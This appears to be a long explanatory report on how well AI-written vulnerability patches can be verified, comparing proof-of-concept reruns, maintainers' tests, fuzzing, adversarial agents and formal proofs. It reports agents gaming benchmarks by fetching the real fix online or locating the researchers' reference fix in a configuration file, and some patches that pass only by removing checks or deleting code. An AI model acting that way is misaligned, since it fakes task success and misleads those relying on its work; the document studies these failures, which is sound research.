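The instructions may have widened the gap. Models that received a proof-of-concept exploit were told to stop once their patch defeated it, but the graders then looked for other paths to the flaw. Trail of Bits considers this unfair to the models, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure their ability. But the same problem could arise in practice, because an organisation that certifies fixes after rerunning the exploit gives whoever writes them much the same target.

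Trail of Bits acknowledges that blocking the exploit does not prove the repair is complete. Wheeler, reviewing the dispute, calls the 86% "far too generous" for that reason. Wheeler also notes that news summaries often left out that 1Password had studied only complex flaws. A maintainer can't tell from either number how often an AI-written fix for an ordinary flaw will work.

### Objections to the scholarship, and 1Password's reply

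Other critics thought the paper fell short of research standards. In *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026) objects that the authors claimed there was very little prior work and cited only 19 sources, mostly company blog posts. They did not cite Meta's AutoPatchBench, which had appeared more than a year earlier. Hussain also lists arithmetic errors and inconsistencies, and complains that the authors called comments from three people in the industry "peer review".

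Hussain, a former Trail of Bits employee, wants more independent scrutiny of AI companies' claims and says that weak work makes this harder. These objections give readers reason to be wary of the paper, but Hussain doesn't offer a better estimate. Readers can use the public dataset to check some of the findings, including the repeated error in the Linux fixes, without trusting the authors' scholarship.

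Ottenheimer's flyingpenguin post goes further and accuses 1Password of publishing numbers that it knew to be wrong. The researchers recorded the grading failures deep in the paper but kept the 26% in the abstract, and the company's August announcement left the failures out. That was poor reporting, but the decision to disclose the failures in the paper and release all the data counts against deliberate deception.

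Hussain wanted a correction or a retraction, and on 26 October 1Password published a partial correction. In August, the company had presented the research with the message that AI-generated patches "still require expert human review". The revised post's new title emphasizes the quality of the information that models receive. Near the top, 1Password now says that the 26% includes prompts of mixed accuracy, and gives the separate rates for correct and incorrect guidance. It concedes that its constraints "may have limited what agentic patching tools could produce", and says a useful next question is whether stronger verification would change the results. According to a note, Hoodlet was an author of the August paper but not of the October updates.

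1Password kept its three main percentages in the revised post and still does not mention that the graders matched human judgments only 65.9% of the time. The revised post also gives fix rates of 31% with correct guidance and 15% with wrong guidance, whereas Ottenheimer quoted the August paper as giving 65.0% and 15.2%. The two pairs may count different outcomes or group the prompts differently, but 1Password does not explain the discrepancy. Until it does, the safest conclusion is that wrong guidance did considerable harm, by an uncertain amount.

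### Would people have done better?

1Password did not ask human developers to fix the same six flaws. Ottenheimer objects that the 26% is therefore "compared to nothing". The lack of a human comparison is a serious gap in an argument for relying on people, even though the argument is about judging fixes rather than writing them.

In its consulting work between 2024 and 2026, Trail of Bits reviewed the first fixes that its clients' developers submitted for 2,265 vulnerabilities and found that 283 of them, or 12.5%, did not fully resolve the problem. The developers maintained the software, had detailed reports and knew that experts would check their work. Their failure rate is far lower than the models' in 1Password's study, but that study used six flaws chosen for difficulty, while Trail of Bits counted the findings of ordinary security reviews. Trail of Bits says that a fair comparison would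 need the same tasks and conditions.

The figure offers some support for expert verdicts. In each of those 283 cases, a skilled reviewer found a fault in a fix that the software's developers had submitted. The data cannot show how many faulty fixes the reviewers passed, because a fix counted as faulty only if the reviewers judged it so.

Patch the Planet provides a record of what happens when experts oversee AI-written fixes. Agents wrote the patches, the firm's engineers directed and checked them, and each project's maintainers decided whether to accept them. By 14 September, maintainers had merged 126 of the 186 submissions they had dealt with. In 33 of the 126, the security part of the fix was repaired or extended to cover more cases during the maintainers' review. So people who knew the codebase improved about a quarter of the accepted fixes after skilled engineers had already checked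 them. Maintainers turned down only four submissions on explicitly technical grounds.

Trail of Bits later examined more than 130 merged submissions and found faults that everyone had missed. It confirmed 21 cases in which a patch had broken something that used to work, but none in which a patch had weakened a security protection.

The patch that 1Password had criticized was for freenginx, a web server that could release a callback it still needed. An agent directed by an engineer wrote a fix that missed one of three vulnerable paths and caused a new crash when a request ended early. The maintainer rejected it and wrote a separate fix, which covered all three paths but caused the same crash. Trail of Bits accepts the criticism of its patch. The maintainer knew the code well enough to cover the path that the agent and the engineer had missed, but did not foresee the crash during cleanup.

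Skilled people may also be unable to read everything. Tim Jarrett of Veracode, a company that tests code for security flaws, told CyberScoop that it would be premature to let agents merge their fixes freely, and that teams should review them like any other change. But Jarrett accepted that the volume of code may make this impossible, and expected some of the review to be automated, preferably with a different tool from the one that wrote the fix. Jarrett suggested that 90 percent of the time, the human check might consist of asking whether the automated review looked good. In those cases, the person signing off would be relying on the AI auditor's judgment.

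## The case for resting the certificate on fuller tests or proofs

Having a person sign the certificate instead of the AI auditor makes little difference if that person mostly relies on the auditor's review. People who favour fuller tests or proofs want the certificate to rest on a definition of "fixed" that is precise enough for a machine to check. Rerunning the attack uses a very narrow definition, that a particular input no longer crashes the program. The maintainers' tests also specify what the program should do instead of crashing. A mathematical proof could, in principle, cover every input.

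### Two fixes for one PHP crash

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) and *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) illustrate the difference with the same bug in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. The two studies are not fully independent, because Xinyu Xing of Northwestern University is an author of both.

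PHP's range() function builds a list from one value to another, such as the numbers from 1 to 10 or the letters from a to f. PHP gives each type of value a code number, and range() added the codes of its two inputs and treated both as text if the total was high enough. Some mixed pairs also reached that total, so PHP tried to read a decimal number as text and crashed.

PHP's developers made range() look at each input's code separately and send mixed pairs to the part of the function that handles numbers. An AI repair tool instead inserted a check that raises an error just before the crash unless both inputs are text. Both fixes stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests.

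PHP's documentation, however, allows calls that mix numbers and text. The developers' new test calls range(9.9, '0'), which crashed PHP according to the test's title, and expects ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9. PHP returns those numbers with the developers' fix but stops with an error with the AI's fix. Both fixes would pass a rerun of the attack, because stopping with an error doesn't count as a crash.

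Le and colleagues write that a fix that stops the PoC but breaks part of a feature is "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance and hides the flaw. That overstates the harm in the PHP example, where the AI's fix would break some websites but also protect them from the crash. The claim better fits fixes that leave the flaw reachable by another route.

### How many passing fixes fail the maintainers' tests

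Le and colleagues collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. They asked a coding agent to fix each one, then put the result through four checks in order:

1. The program builds.
2. The PoC no longer triggers the crash in any of ten runs, because some flaws appear only intermittently.
3. The project's existing tests pass.
4. The maintainers' tests pass.

They did this once with each of three Claude models:

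| Model that wrote the fixes | Stopped the crash | Passed existing tests | Passed maintainers' tests | Share of crash-stopping fixes that failed the maintainers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

Opus 4.7 stopped 101 of the 112 crashes, but 33 of those 101 fixes failed the maintainers' tests. That failure rate, about 33%, is within the 20 to 40% range that Team Atlanta found by reading fixes that had passed automatic checks. Almost every fix passed the existing tests, including most of the fixes that failed the maintainers' tests, so an auditor that reruns the attack and then the existing tests may learn little more than it would from rerunning the attack alone.

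The models are getting better on both measures, and stronger ones have appeared since. Le and colleagues also warn that their collection favours well-maintained projects because it includes only bugs whose fixes came with a test.

Yu and colleagues ran a larger experiment with older models. Their test set, PVBench, contains 209 vulnerabilities from 20 C and C++ projects, including PHP, Python and Chrome's JavaScript engine. They ran three repair tools, each with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and made five attempts at every vulnerability with each combination. They first accepted any fix that defeated the PoC and passed the existing tests, then ran the maintainers' tests on the accepted fixes. Of the 2,952 accepted fixes, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the maintainers' tests. The failure rate ranged from 32% to 50% across the six combinations of tool and model.

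For 28% of the vulnerabilities, the tools produced fixes that passed the first stage, but all of these fixes failed the second. Team Atlanta asked for more attempts and used a model to choose the best, but this approach cannot help if none of the candidates is sound.

Yu and colleagues then compared the fixes with the developers' own by hand. They attributed 680 of the 1,250 failures to breaking the program's specified behaviour, as in the PHP example, 515 to a mistaken root cause, and 55 to poor coding practices. In one of those 55, from the compiler project LLVM, the AI added a check for numbers that grow too large, but the programming language's rules allow a compiler to delete the check as written, so it might appear in the source code and be missing from the finished program.

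As with the PHP fix, some of the rejected fixes may still have closed the vulnerability. Yu and colleagues also counted a root cause as mistaken whenever the fix changed a different function from the developers' fix. Changing a different function often suggests that a fix treats the symptom, but a sound fix can sometimes go in more than one place.

Passing the maintainers' tests did not guarantee a sound fix either. Of the 1,702 fixes that passed, about 74% were equivalent to the developers' fix, and another 16% worked but were slower or clumsier. The remaining 172, about 10%, only bypassed a check, for example by removing it or by reserving far more memory than the program needed.

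These results give a rough estimate of how much the fuller tests improve a certificate. If the 1,250 rejected fixes were all bad, and the only bad ones among the rest were the 172 that got round a check, then 52% of the certificates based on the first stage would have been true, compared with 90% of those based on the maintainers' tests. The tests would have passed about 12% of the bad fixes (*b* in the formula for how many certificates are true). If some of the rejected fixes were sound, the improvement would be smaller.

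### When the test is wrong

Maintainers write a test with their own fix in mind, so the test may reject a different fix that works equally well. Some of PVBench's tests require a particular type of error or an exact message, so a fix that safely rejects the malicious input but produces a different error or message would fail them.

In *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, Gatti Pinheiro (2026) built CVE-Bench, a test set of 20 vulnerabilities in Python projects, and used it to compare five models. Gatti Pinheiro found that five of the security tests rejected valid fixes and corrected those tests on 28 May 2026. Every model's score then rose by 3 to 7 percentage points.

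Gatti Pinheiro had planned to use maintainers' tests, but many fixes came with none, so Claude Sonnet wrote most of these tests from the real fixes. Each test had to fail on the vulnerable code and pass on the fixed code. A test could do both and still reject a different sound fix, whether Claude or a maintainer wrote it.

The problem can be much larger. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a popular benchmark for fixing ordinary bugs, with tests taken from real projects. Experienced engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task had not mentioned. One test imported a function by a name that appeared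 nowhere in the task, so any solution that used another name failed.

OpenAI chose problems that a model had trouble with, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. But the dispute here is also about failures, and some of the 33 fixes by Opus 4.7 that stopped the crash but failed the maintainers' tests may have been sound.

Le and colleagues accept that such tests can be incomplete or too narrow. They recommend reporting the share of fixes that pass them as a lower bound on quality, alongside the share that stop the crash. For Opus 4.7, this would put the true share of good fixes between 61% and 90%. The true share could still be below 61%, because Yu and colleagues found bad fixes among those that passed.

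Defenders of fuller tests can also point out that a test that rejects a sound fix only raises a false alarm, and that people can find and correct a faulty test, as Gatti Pinheiro did.

A harder objection to answer is that an auditor of a new flaw won't have these tests, since they arrive only with the real fix. For this reason, Yu and colleagues say their method is mainly suited to evaluating repair tools, and they leave creating such tests from scratch to future work. The maintainers' test may also miss a gap if their own fix is incomplete in the same way. While building CVE-Bench, Gatti Pinheiro noticed that some maintainers' fixes were insufficient and others closed the reported vulnerability but introduced another.

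### Scores that rise without better fixes

The way researchers set up a test can also change the results. When Le and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test each C or C++ project, it stopped 23 of 25 crashes instead of 18. The number of fixes that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 7 to 9.

Showing the model the PoC had a similar effect on the 62 Go bugs, where the PoC was a short, readable program. Sixteen more fixes stopped the crash, but only four more passed the maintainers' tests. For the 25 C and C++ bugs, where the PoC was usually an unreadable data file, showing it made no difference to either score.

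Agents sometimes found the answer instead of working it out. Le and colleagues describe three runs of Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5:

- **Web search:** the agent had fetched the developers' real fix by its fourth action, and later cited the page in its report.
- **Project history:** the agent looked up an earlier fix for a related bug and copied it almost line for line.
- **A configuration file:** the agent found the location of the reference fix that the researchers used for checking, and made identical changes.

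Le and colleagues point out that searching the project's history was reasonable, since a human developer would do the same. But the test then measures the ability to look up a fix rather than to write one. Better tests can't detect this, because a copy of the maintainers' fix will pass the maintainers' tests. Le and colleagues' standard setup blocks web tools and removes the history, but six of the 13 collections they surveyed, including ARVO, keep the full history.

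Models can also memorize answers during training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the real fix for some of the ordinary bugs. In one task, the tests required a setting that the description did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2 supplied it after recalling that a later version of the software had introduced it.

A newly discovered vulnerability has no published fix for an agent to copy, so scores on old bugs may exaggerate how many of the fixes an auditor receives will be sound. However, leaks do not explain why so many fixes stop the crash but fail the maintainers' tests. If the agents had mostly copied the real fix, their fixes would have passed those tests too.

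The setup can also cause false failures. In the Fiber project, an agent repaired the flaw correctly and updated a test file to match. The maintainers' tests changed the same lines, so the evaluation program could not install them and recorded the fix as a failure. Le and colleagues say this kind of clash can affect up to about 32% of cases in a full run. They now restore the original test files before adding the maintainers' tests.

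### Writing down what must always be true

An auditor without maintainers' tests can still check a general rule about the program. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, an essay on checking AI's security reasoning, describes CODE-AUGUR, a system from the National University of Singapore. When its model judges a piece of code safe, the model must write the condition that makes the code safe into the program as an automatic check. A fuzzer then searches for inputs that violate that condition.

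In GPSD, software that reads satellite-navigation receivers, the model wrote a rule that the number of visible satellites must stay below the number of slots reserved for them. Maintainers later fixed an overflow by limiting a loop in one function. Ordinary error detectors no longer found anything wrong, but the program still broke the rule because about ten other parts of it were copying unchecked values into the same variable. Over the next four months, the rule exposed further faults as the maintainers made repairs, until they realized they had reserved too few slots.

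Here a written rule caught an incomplete fix that people had written, and nobody needed to know the correct fix in advance. But the fuzzer still tries only some inputs. And if the model misunderstands what the program should do, it may write that misunderstanding into the rule, and a bad fix could then satisfy the rule.

### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

A proof shows that a program meets its specification for every permitted input, not just a sample of them. The specification states exactly what the program must do, in a formal language. Someone constructs the proof, and a separate program checks each step.

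Machine-checked proof suits AI well because a persuasive but faulty argument should fail the check. In Lean, a widely used proof system, a small program called the kernel decides whether a proof is accepted. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) gives this as a reason for using Lean with language models, because people have to trust the kernel but not the model that wrote the proof. A certificate based on such a proof would not depend on its author's reputation.

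A proof would cover only what its specification covers. Meta's toy function, for example, copies text into an eight-character space. A proof that it never writes outside that space, however long the text, would rule out every overflow, including the ones nobody had tried. But a version that copies nothing would satisfy the same specification. To exclude that version, the specification must also define what the function should do with short text, and somebody has to decide whether it may truncate long text.

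AI has made it much easier to write long proofs. According to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Anthropic has produced a complete Lean proof of that theorem, in 13 million lines. The theorem takes one line to state, but nobody has an equally clear statement of everything a web browser should do. If a model writes the specification as well as the proof, someone still has to judge whether the specification describes the right behaviour, instead of judging the fix directly.

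The financial system Balancer shows that a formally verified system can still be open to attack if its specification is incomplete. According to Rekt's *Balancer*, the security firm Certora formally verified important properties of Balancer's second version in 2022 that concerned its solvency, or ability to pay what it owed. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) reports that attackers used a rounding error to take more than $100 million in November 2025. The properties Certora verified had evidently not ruled out this attack.

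Proved code also relies on other software. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a data-compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. Fuzzing revealed a memory overflow in the Lean runtime, which Lean programs need to run. According to sambowne and Spindler (2026), in *Infosec Decoded Season 6 #27*, it was one of two bugs found, both outside the proved code.

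The proof checker itself can have bugs. Trail of Bits used a bug in Lean, present in all stable versions up to 4.33.1, to make it accept a very short, bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An attacker or a careless model could have used a flaw like this to get a false claim certified. Once people discover such a bug, though, they can fix the checker and rerun it on old proofs, which is easier than asking experts to reconsider thousands of past verdicts.

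### Who argues for proof, and what they have shown

The most enthusiastic supporters include companies that sell verification. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that defenders will lose if they only try to patch flaws faster than attackers find them. Galois wants developers to prove critical components correct before release, and expects AI to make this affordable. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* cites Rob McHenry of DARPA, who argued that combining language models with formal methods could "virtually eliminate software vulnerabilities" in critical infrastructure.

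This is mainly an argument for building software differently. It is less useful to a maintainer who must decide today whether a patch to an old, unproved program works.

There appears to be no published machine-checked proof that a fix for a catalogued, real-world vulnerability fully removes it. The most impressive recent work is on encryption code rather than fixes of this kind. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs about new code for an encryption library that Windows uses. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, used AI to prove properties of production encryption code. Both projects benefit because encryption methods already have precise mathematical definitions, which most software lacks.

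Researchers have applied weaker formal checks to AI-written repairs. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) describes a system in which a model repairs code and a tool called ESBMC then formally checks the patch. *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code* (2026) used KLEE, a tool that explores many paths through a program at once, but only on small programs for tasks such as sorting and arithmetic.

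Some of these checks also look for violations only within a set number of steps. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026), which has AI agents prepare real code for such a tool, describes this limit in bounded model checking. If the limit is 20 steps and an attack needs 21, the tool can report that the property holds even though the program is still vulnerable.

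## Does a failed attack show that the flaw is gone?

Anyone who closes a ticket because the PoC has stopped working is assuming that every other attack would fail too. *PoCo* (2025), discussing smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), points out that a correct patch must block every path to the flaw, whereas an exploit needs only one. Rerunning the PoC can therefore show that a fix has failed, but not that it is complete. People who would accept a rerun disagree with their critics about whether incomplete fixes are rare enough to tolerate.

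A patch can also block a PoC by coincidence. Suppose an attack needs two steps and the PoC completed only the first. A patch that removes the first step will stop the PoC, but nobody will have tested the flaw itself.

### A fault in the compiler, a crash in the virtual machine

A flaw in mruby, a lightweight version of the programming language Ruby, shows how a fix can stop an attack without removing the fault behind it. mruby's compiler translates a program into simple instructions, which a virtual machine then carries out. Both must use the same method to pass arguments, the values that a program gives to a function. The compiler passes up to 14 arguments one by one. If there are 15 or more, it has to pass them as a single list, called an array.

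In one kind of assignment, the compiler passes two extra values with the arguments, so it should start packing the arguments into an array at 13. One line of the compiler set the limit to 13, but a later line checked for 14, so the compiler could pass 15 values unpacked. The virtual machine interprets a count of 15 as a packed array, so it treated an ordinary value as the array's location and read memory it should not have read. The public catalogue lists this flaw as CVE-2022-1276.

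The crash stack, which is the list of functions running at the moment of a crash, listed only the virtual machine's functions because the compiler had already finished. mruby's developers corrected the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check, at the point of the crash, that the value was an array. This stopped the PoC, but *PatchBench* describes two remaining problems. The check protects only one of several routines that read arguments, so a similar assignment can still cause a bad read elsewhere. And if the first ordinary argument is an array, the virtual machine treats it as the whole argument list and continues with the wrong data. Nothing crashes in that case, so an auditor that watches only for crashes would miss the error.

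AI agents can trace a fault back this far. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque et al., 2026) describes a different mruby flaw that also began in the compiler and crashed the virtual machine. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.2, wrote a tool to make the compiled instructions readable, found the faulty step and corrected it. Kumushi, an agent the researchers built specifically to find root causes, only added a check at the crash site. Both fixes stopped the PoC, so rerunning it could not have shown which one corrected the underlying fault.

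### From a hard test to an easy one

In 2025, language models still had difficulty stopping the original attack. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on repairing 23 vulnerabilities in Python software. A repair counted as successful only if the original exploit failed. The best model repaired 5 of the 23 (22%), and the average was about 7%. Most attempts failed because the model changed the wrong code.

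A year later, the three strongest agents in *PatchBench* stopped the original attack in more than 97% of tasks. The comparison is loose because the 2025 models saw only the affected files, while the 2026 agents could explore a whole project and rerun the PoC as they worked. Even so, a clean rerun is now weaker evidence that a fix works, because most bad fixes used to fail this test and most now pass it.

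*The History Is the Detector* reports that all 23 of its AI-written fixes passed its check with the proof-of-concept attack. Only 11 of those fixes were for an independent project, and the results came from the agent's own record. The researchers did not rerun the checks.

### How many certificates a single PoC gets wrong

*PatchBench*, published in September 2026, measures how many AI-written fixes pass a rerun but fail a fuller check. Its 213 repair tasks come from 32 C and C++ projects. The researchers chose flaws whose real fix lay outside the crash stack, moved each one into a newer version of its project, and rewrote the surrounding code so that an agent could not repeat a fix it remembered. They also prepared a reference fix for each task by hand. Each of 11 agents received the code, the crash report, the PoC and the commands for rerunning it, and was told to repair the root cause.

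The researchers first reran the original PoC. They then tried other inputs that crashed the unpatched program, collected in two ten-minute rounds of fuzzing. The round that started from the PoC produced a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw, and the more general round produced 4. Finally, they checked that the program still behaved properly. Harmless inputs had to cause no memory errors and give the same output as the reference version, and the project's own tests had to pass.

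| Agent that wrote the fixes | Stopped the original PoC | Also stopped the further crashing inputs | Also preserved behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

When every fix that stopped the proof-of-concept (PoC) attack was counted as a success, the agents' success rates were on average 1.83 times as high as under the full check. An auditor that relied on the PoC alone would have certified fixes for 97 or 98 of every 100 tasks for each of the top three agents, and 38 to 41 of those fixes would have failed the full check.

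Between 16 and 22 of the fixes failed on the further crashing inputs, so the old flaw could still crash the program. Certifying any of these fixes would have given false assurance. The other fixes stopped all the crashing inputs but changed what the program did, and some of them also left the fault in place. The researchers read the 18 Codex fixes that failed only the comparison of outputs and judged that none properly repaired the vulnerability. Fifteen changed code downstream of the fault, and three rejected valid input.

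The full check can also pass incomplete fixes. When the researchers read Codex fixes that had passed it, they found that 7.1% left part of the root cause unrepaired.

*PatchBench* excludes flaws whose fix is on the crash stack, which makes it harder than a typical set of vulnerabilities, so an auditor of ordinary fixes should expect fewer bad ones. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's final score only from 59.2% to 61.5%, so a tight budget does not explain the results.

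How often an agent stopped the original attacks was also a poor guide to how far its fixes could be trusted. OpenHands with GPT-5 stopped 96.2% of the attacks, but only 44% of those fixes passed the full check. RoboDuck, a system from the AI Cyber Challenge, stopped only 46.5% and solved the fewest tasks. Yet 64% of its fixes that stopped the attack also passed the full check, the highest share among the 11 agents, possibly because RoboDuck lets its model end a run when it has low confidence in a fix, so fewer doubtful fixes reach the test.

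### Fixes at the crash site and fixes from memory

Of the 81 Codex fixes that stopped the PoC but failed the full check, 41 resembled the mruby fix, adding a local check near the crash that did not cover other inputs. In RDKit, a chemistry program, Codex enlarged one list just before it overflowed, but other inputs could still put the same bad values into other lists. Buttercup, Trail of Bits' system from the AI Cyber Challenge, instead stopped an overflow in the network tool nDPI by deleting the whole block of code that extracted details of encrypted connections.

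This pattern also appears in the older SEC-bench tasks, where Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original PoC 97.3% of the time. It changed a function on the crash stack in 81% of its fixes. The developers had made their repair outside the crash stack in 92 of the 300 tasks, but 64% of Codex's fixes for those tasks still changed a function on the stack.

The crash site is often the right place for a repair. Wang, Basque and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 60% of fixes changed a function on the crash stack. An auditor therefore can't reject a fix just because it changes only the crash site, but should examine it more closely if the bad data came from somewhere else.

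Agents may also repeat real fixes that they memorized during training. To look for this, *PatchBench* scores how closely each AI-written patch resembles the developers' own:

score = 0.3·*W* + 0.3·*K* + 0.2·*T* + 0.2·*D*

Here *W* is the overlap in wording between the two patches, and *K* is the same overlap with extra weight on programming keywords. *T* compares the structure of the code around the changes, and *D* compares how data moves through it. Each part ranges from 0 to 1, and the researchers treated a score above 0.75 as a sign of memorization.

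On SEC-bench, an average of 25% of the fixes from three agents crossed that threshold. The figure was 11% when the same models received only the vulnerable code and could not explore the project. The researchers suspect that seeing more of the project helps a model recall the fix. But it may also help an agent work out the right fix, and a missing length check can have only one natural repair. A close match is therefore weaker evidence of memorization than the 25% figure makes it seem.

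On the *PatchBench* tasks, the share fell to between 0 and 1.4%. Some of that drop was inevitable because the researchers had rewritten the code so that the old fixes no longer fitted. Still, with a share this low, recall cannot explain the agents' results on these tasks.

### What further attacks catch

Trying more attacks should give stronger evidence that a flaw is gone, and results from Wang, Basque and colleagues help estimate how much stronger. They gave Codex, running GPT-5.2, 178 flaws in C and C++ programs, chosen without regard to where the fix was located. Codex produced 174 fixes that stopped the PoC and passed the project's tests. The researchers then tested those fixes against inputs from 12 hours of fuzzing that started from the original PoC. On these inputs, 21 fixes failed, leaving 153.

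Of the 174 fixes that passed the PoC and the tests, 21 failed during 12 hours of fuzzing. Three graduate students with experience in vulnerability research judged each of the remaining 153 without knowing which tool had written it. By majority vote, they decided that 119 repaired the root cause and 34 treated only a symptom. Fuzzing therefore caught 21 of the 55 fixes that were bad by this standard.

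Let *p* be the share of passing fixes that are bad, and *q* the share of those bad fixes that a further search exposes. If the search never rejects a sound fix, the share of bad fixes among the survivors is

*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*).

In this experiment, *p* was about 0.32 and *q* about 0.38, so the search reduced the share of bad fixes from 32% to 22%. For the top three agents in *PatchBench*, the further crashing inputs reduced that share from about 40% to 25–28%. These improvements are worthwhile, but more than a fifth of the certificates would still have been wrong in both studies.

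This calculation may be too harsh on the rerun. *PatchBench* counts a fix that breaks a feature as bad, but no attack could expose that fault. A fix that treats only a symptom may happen to block every route to the flaw. And 88% of Codex's passing fixes withstood 12 hours of fuzzing, which suggests that for ordinary memory errors, an attacker would often need more than a slight variation of the PoC.

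Fuzzing changes inputs more or less blindly, whereas a real attacker can study the patch. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) used one AI agent to write a fix and another to attack the patched program. Both agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the test covered 101 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java software. In 41 of the 101 runs, a fix blocked the original proof of concept (PoC), but the attacking agent later produced a new working PoC for the same vulnerability. The researchers confirmed each bypass by running it.

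When three other models each played both fixer and attacker, the attacker succeeded in 31% of runs with GPT-5.6-luna, 35% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 47% with GLM 5.2. These rates depend on each model's skill at both fixing and attacking, so they can't be used to rank the models as attackers.

Iranmanesh and colleagues call 41% an upper bound on the share of runs with a distinct bypass. Their system rejected exact repeats, but nobody checked whether each new proof of concept used a different idea or only disguised the old one. This matters for counting separate weaknesses, but much less for a certificate, which is false if any attack on the named vulnerability still works.

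After every bypass, the first agent repaired the program again, for up to four rounds. The attacker kept finding bypasses in later rounds, succeeding in 37% of the runs that reached a second round and in about half of the few that reached a third or fourth. Four runs reached the four-round limit with the attacker still succeeding.

The researchers tested the final fixes with 324 attacks that people had written separately and that neither agent had seen. These attacks all failed against the developers' official fixes. A fix that Haiku wrote in one pass, without a PoC, blocked an average of 78.1% of the attacks on each vulnerability. The full process raised that average to 84.7% and the cost per vulnerability from $0.45 to $2.09. It produced 98 accepted fixes, but 22 of them still let at least one of the unseen attacks through.

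### Flaws that do not crash

Most of this evidence concerns memory errors in C and C++, where a testing tool can stop the program at the first bad access and report it. Many other flaws never cause a crash. For example, a web page may display another customer's records without any error. For flaws like these, someone has to define what counts as a successful attack before an auditor can tell that one has failed.

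Other kinds of flaw seem at least as prone to incomplete fixes. In the experiment by Iranmanesh and colleagues, 60 of the 101 vulnerabilities were in Java programs. Most of these let an attacker reach files outside a permitted folder, run code or commands, or plant a script in a web page. The attacking agent found a bypass in 29 of the 60 Java runs (48%) and 12 of the 41 C and C++ runs (29%). The two groups came from different collections, so the programming language or the type of flaw may not explain the whole difference.

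In *Web Application Vulnerability Repair via Context-Aware Fault Localization and Directed Differential Fuzzing*, Wang and Meng tested a repair system on 96 flaws in PHP web applications. In 67 of them, an attacker could insert commands into a database query. The system reran the proof-of-concept attack on each AI-written fix, then sent variants of the attack and ordinary requests to both the original and the patched application. With GPT-5 writing the fixes, it repaired 91 of the 96 flaws. When the researchers removed the tests that used variants and ordinary requests, it repaired 80, and the number of flaws for which it failed to produce a good patch rose from 2 to 13.

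GPT-5 wrote about 143 patches that blocked the original PoC attack. Of these, 91 succeeded, and the rest were discarded for problems the PoC had missed. A variant of the attack still worked against 25 of the 143 (17%), and another 27 contained code errors or broke the application. Because the system kept retrying difficult flaws, these figures overstate how often a first attempt would fail in this way.

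There is much less evidence about flaws in a program's logic, such as mistakes in who is allowed to do what. *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) tested 319 fixes that a Gemini Flash model wrote for 64 Java vulnerabilities (the paper gives the model's version as 2.0 in one place and 3.0 in others). Only 79 of the fixes (24.8%) blocked the attack and passed the project's tests. Another 33 (10.3%) passed the tests but left the attack working. That share was 35% among fixes for permission flaws, though there were only 20 such fixes.

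These results support rerunning the attack as a minimum check. All 33 of those fixes would have passed a check using only the project's tests, but a rerun would have caught every one. The tests added little to the rerun, since they rejected only one of the 80 fixes that blocked the attack.

Al-Maamari also tried to measure partial success with a score that weights security and the share of tests passed equally. A fix that did not compile scored zero. Fixes averaged 0.83 for preserving the program's functions and 0.25 for security, and almost none scored just short of full marks. Al-Maamari concludes that models either understand a vulnerability or do not, with little in between.

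A failed attack in this study does not show that the flaw is gone, because a fix that closed only the tested route could receive full credit for security. A fix would receive no credit if the attack still worked, even if it had closed nine routes out of ten. Nobody tried variants of the attack against the 80 fixes that blocked it, so the study cannot show how many of those fixes were complete.

### When a search finds nothing

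A working bypass shows that the certificate is false, and anyone can run it to check. When a search finds no bypass, the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was, which the formula above represents as *q*, the share of bad fixes that the search exposes. Researchers can estimate *q* for old flaws by comparing the results with expert judgments or unseen attacks, but an auditor of a new fix has nothing to compare with. If *q* is close to zero, the share of bad fixes among those that pass is almost the same as it was among all fixes before the search.

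One of the Java fixes shows that a failed attack can be misleading. For a flaw in the utility library Hutool, the attacking agent in the study by Iranmanesh and colleagues found no bypass, so the process accepted the fix without further hardening. That fix blocked only one of five unseen attacks, while the fix the same model had written without a PoC blocked four. The researchers think the PoC had led the model to close only one route of attack.

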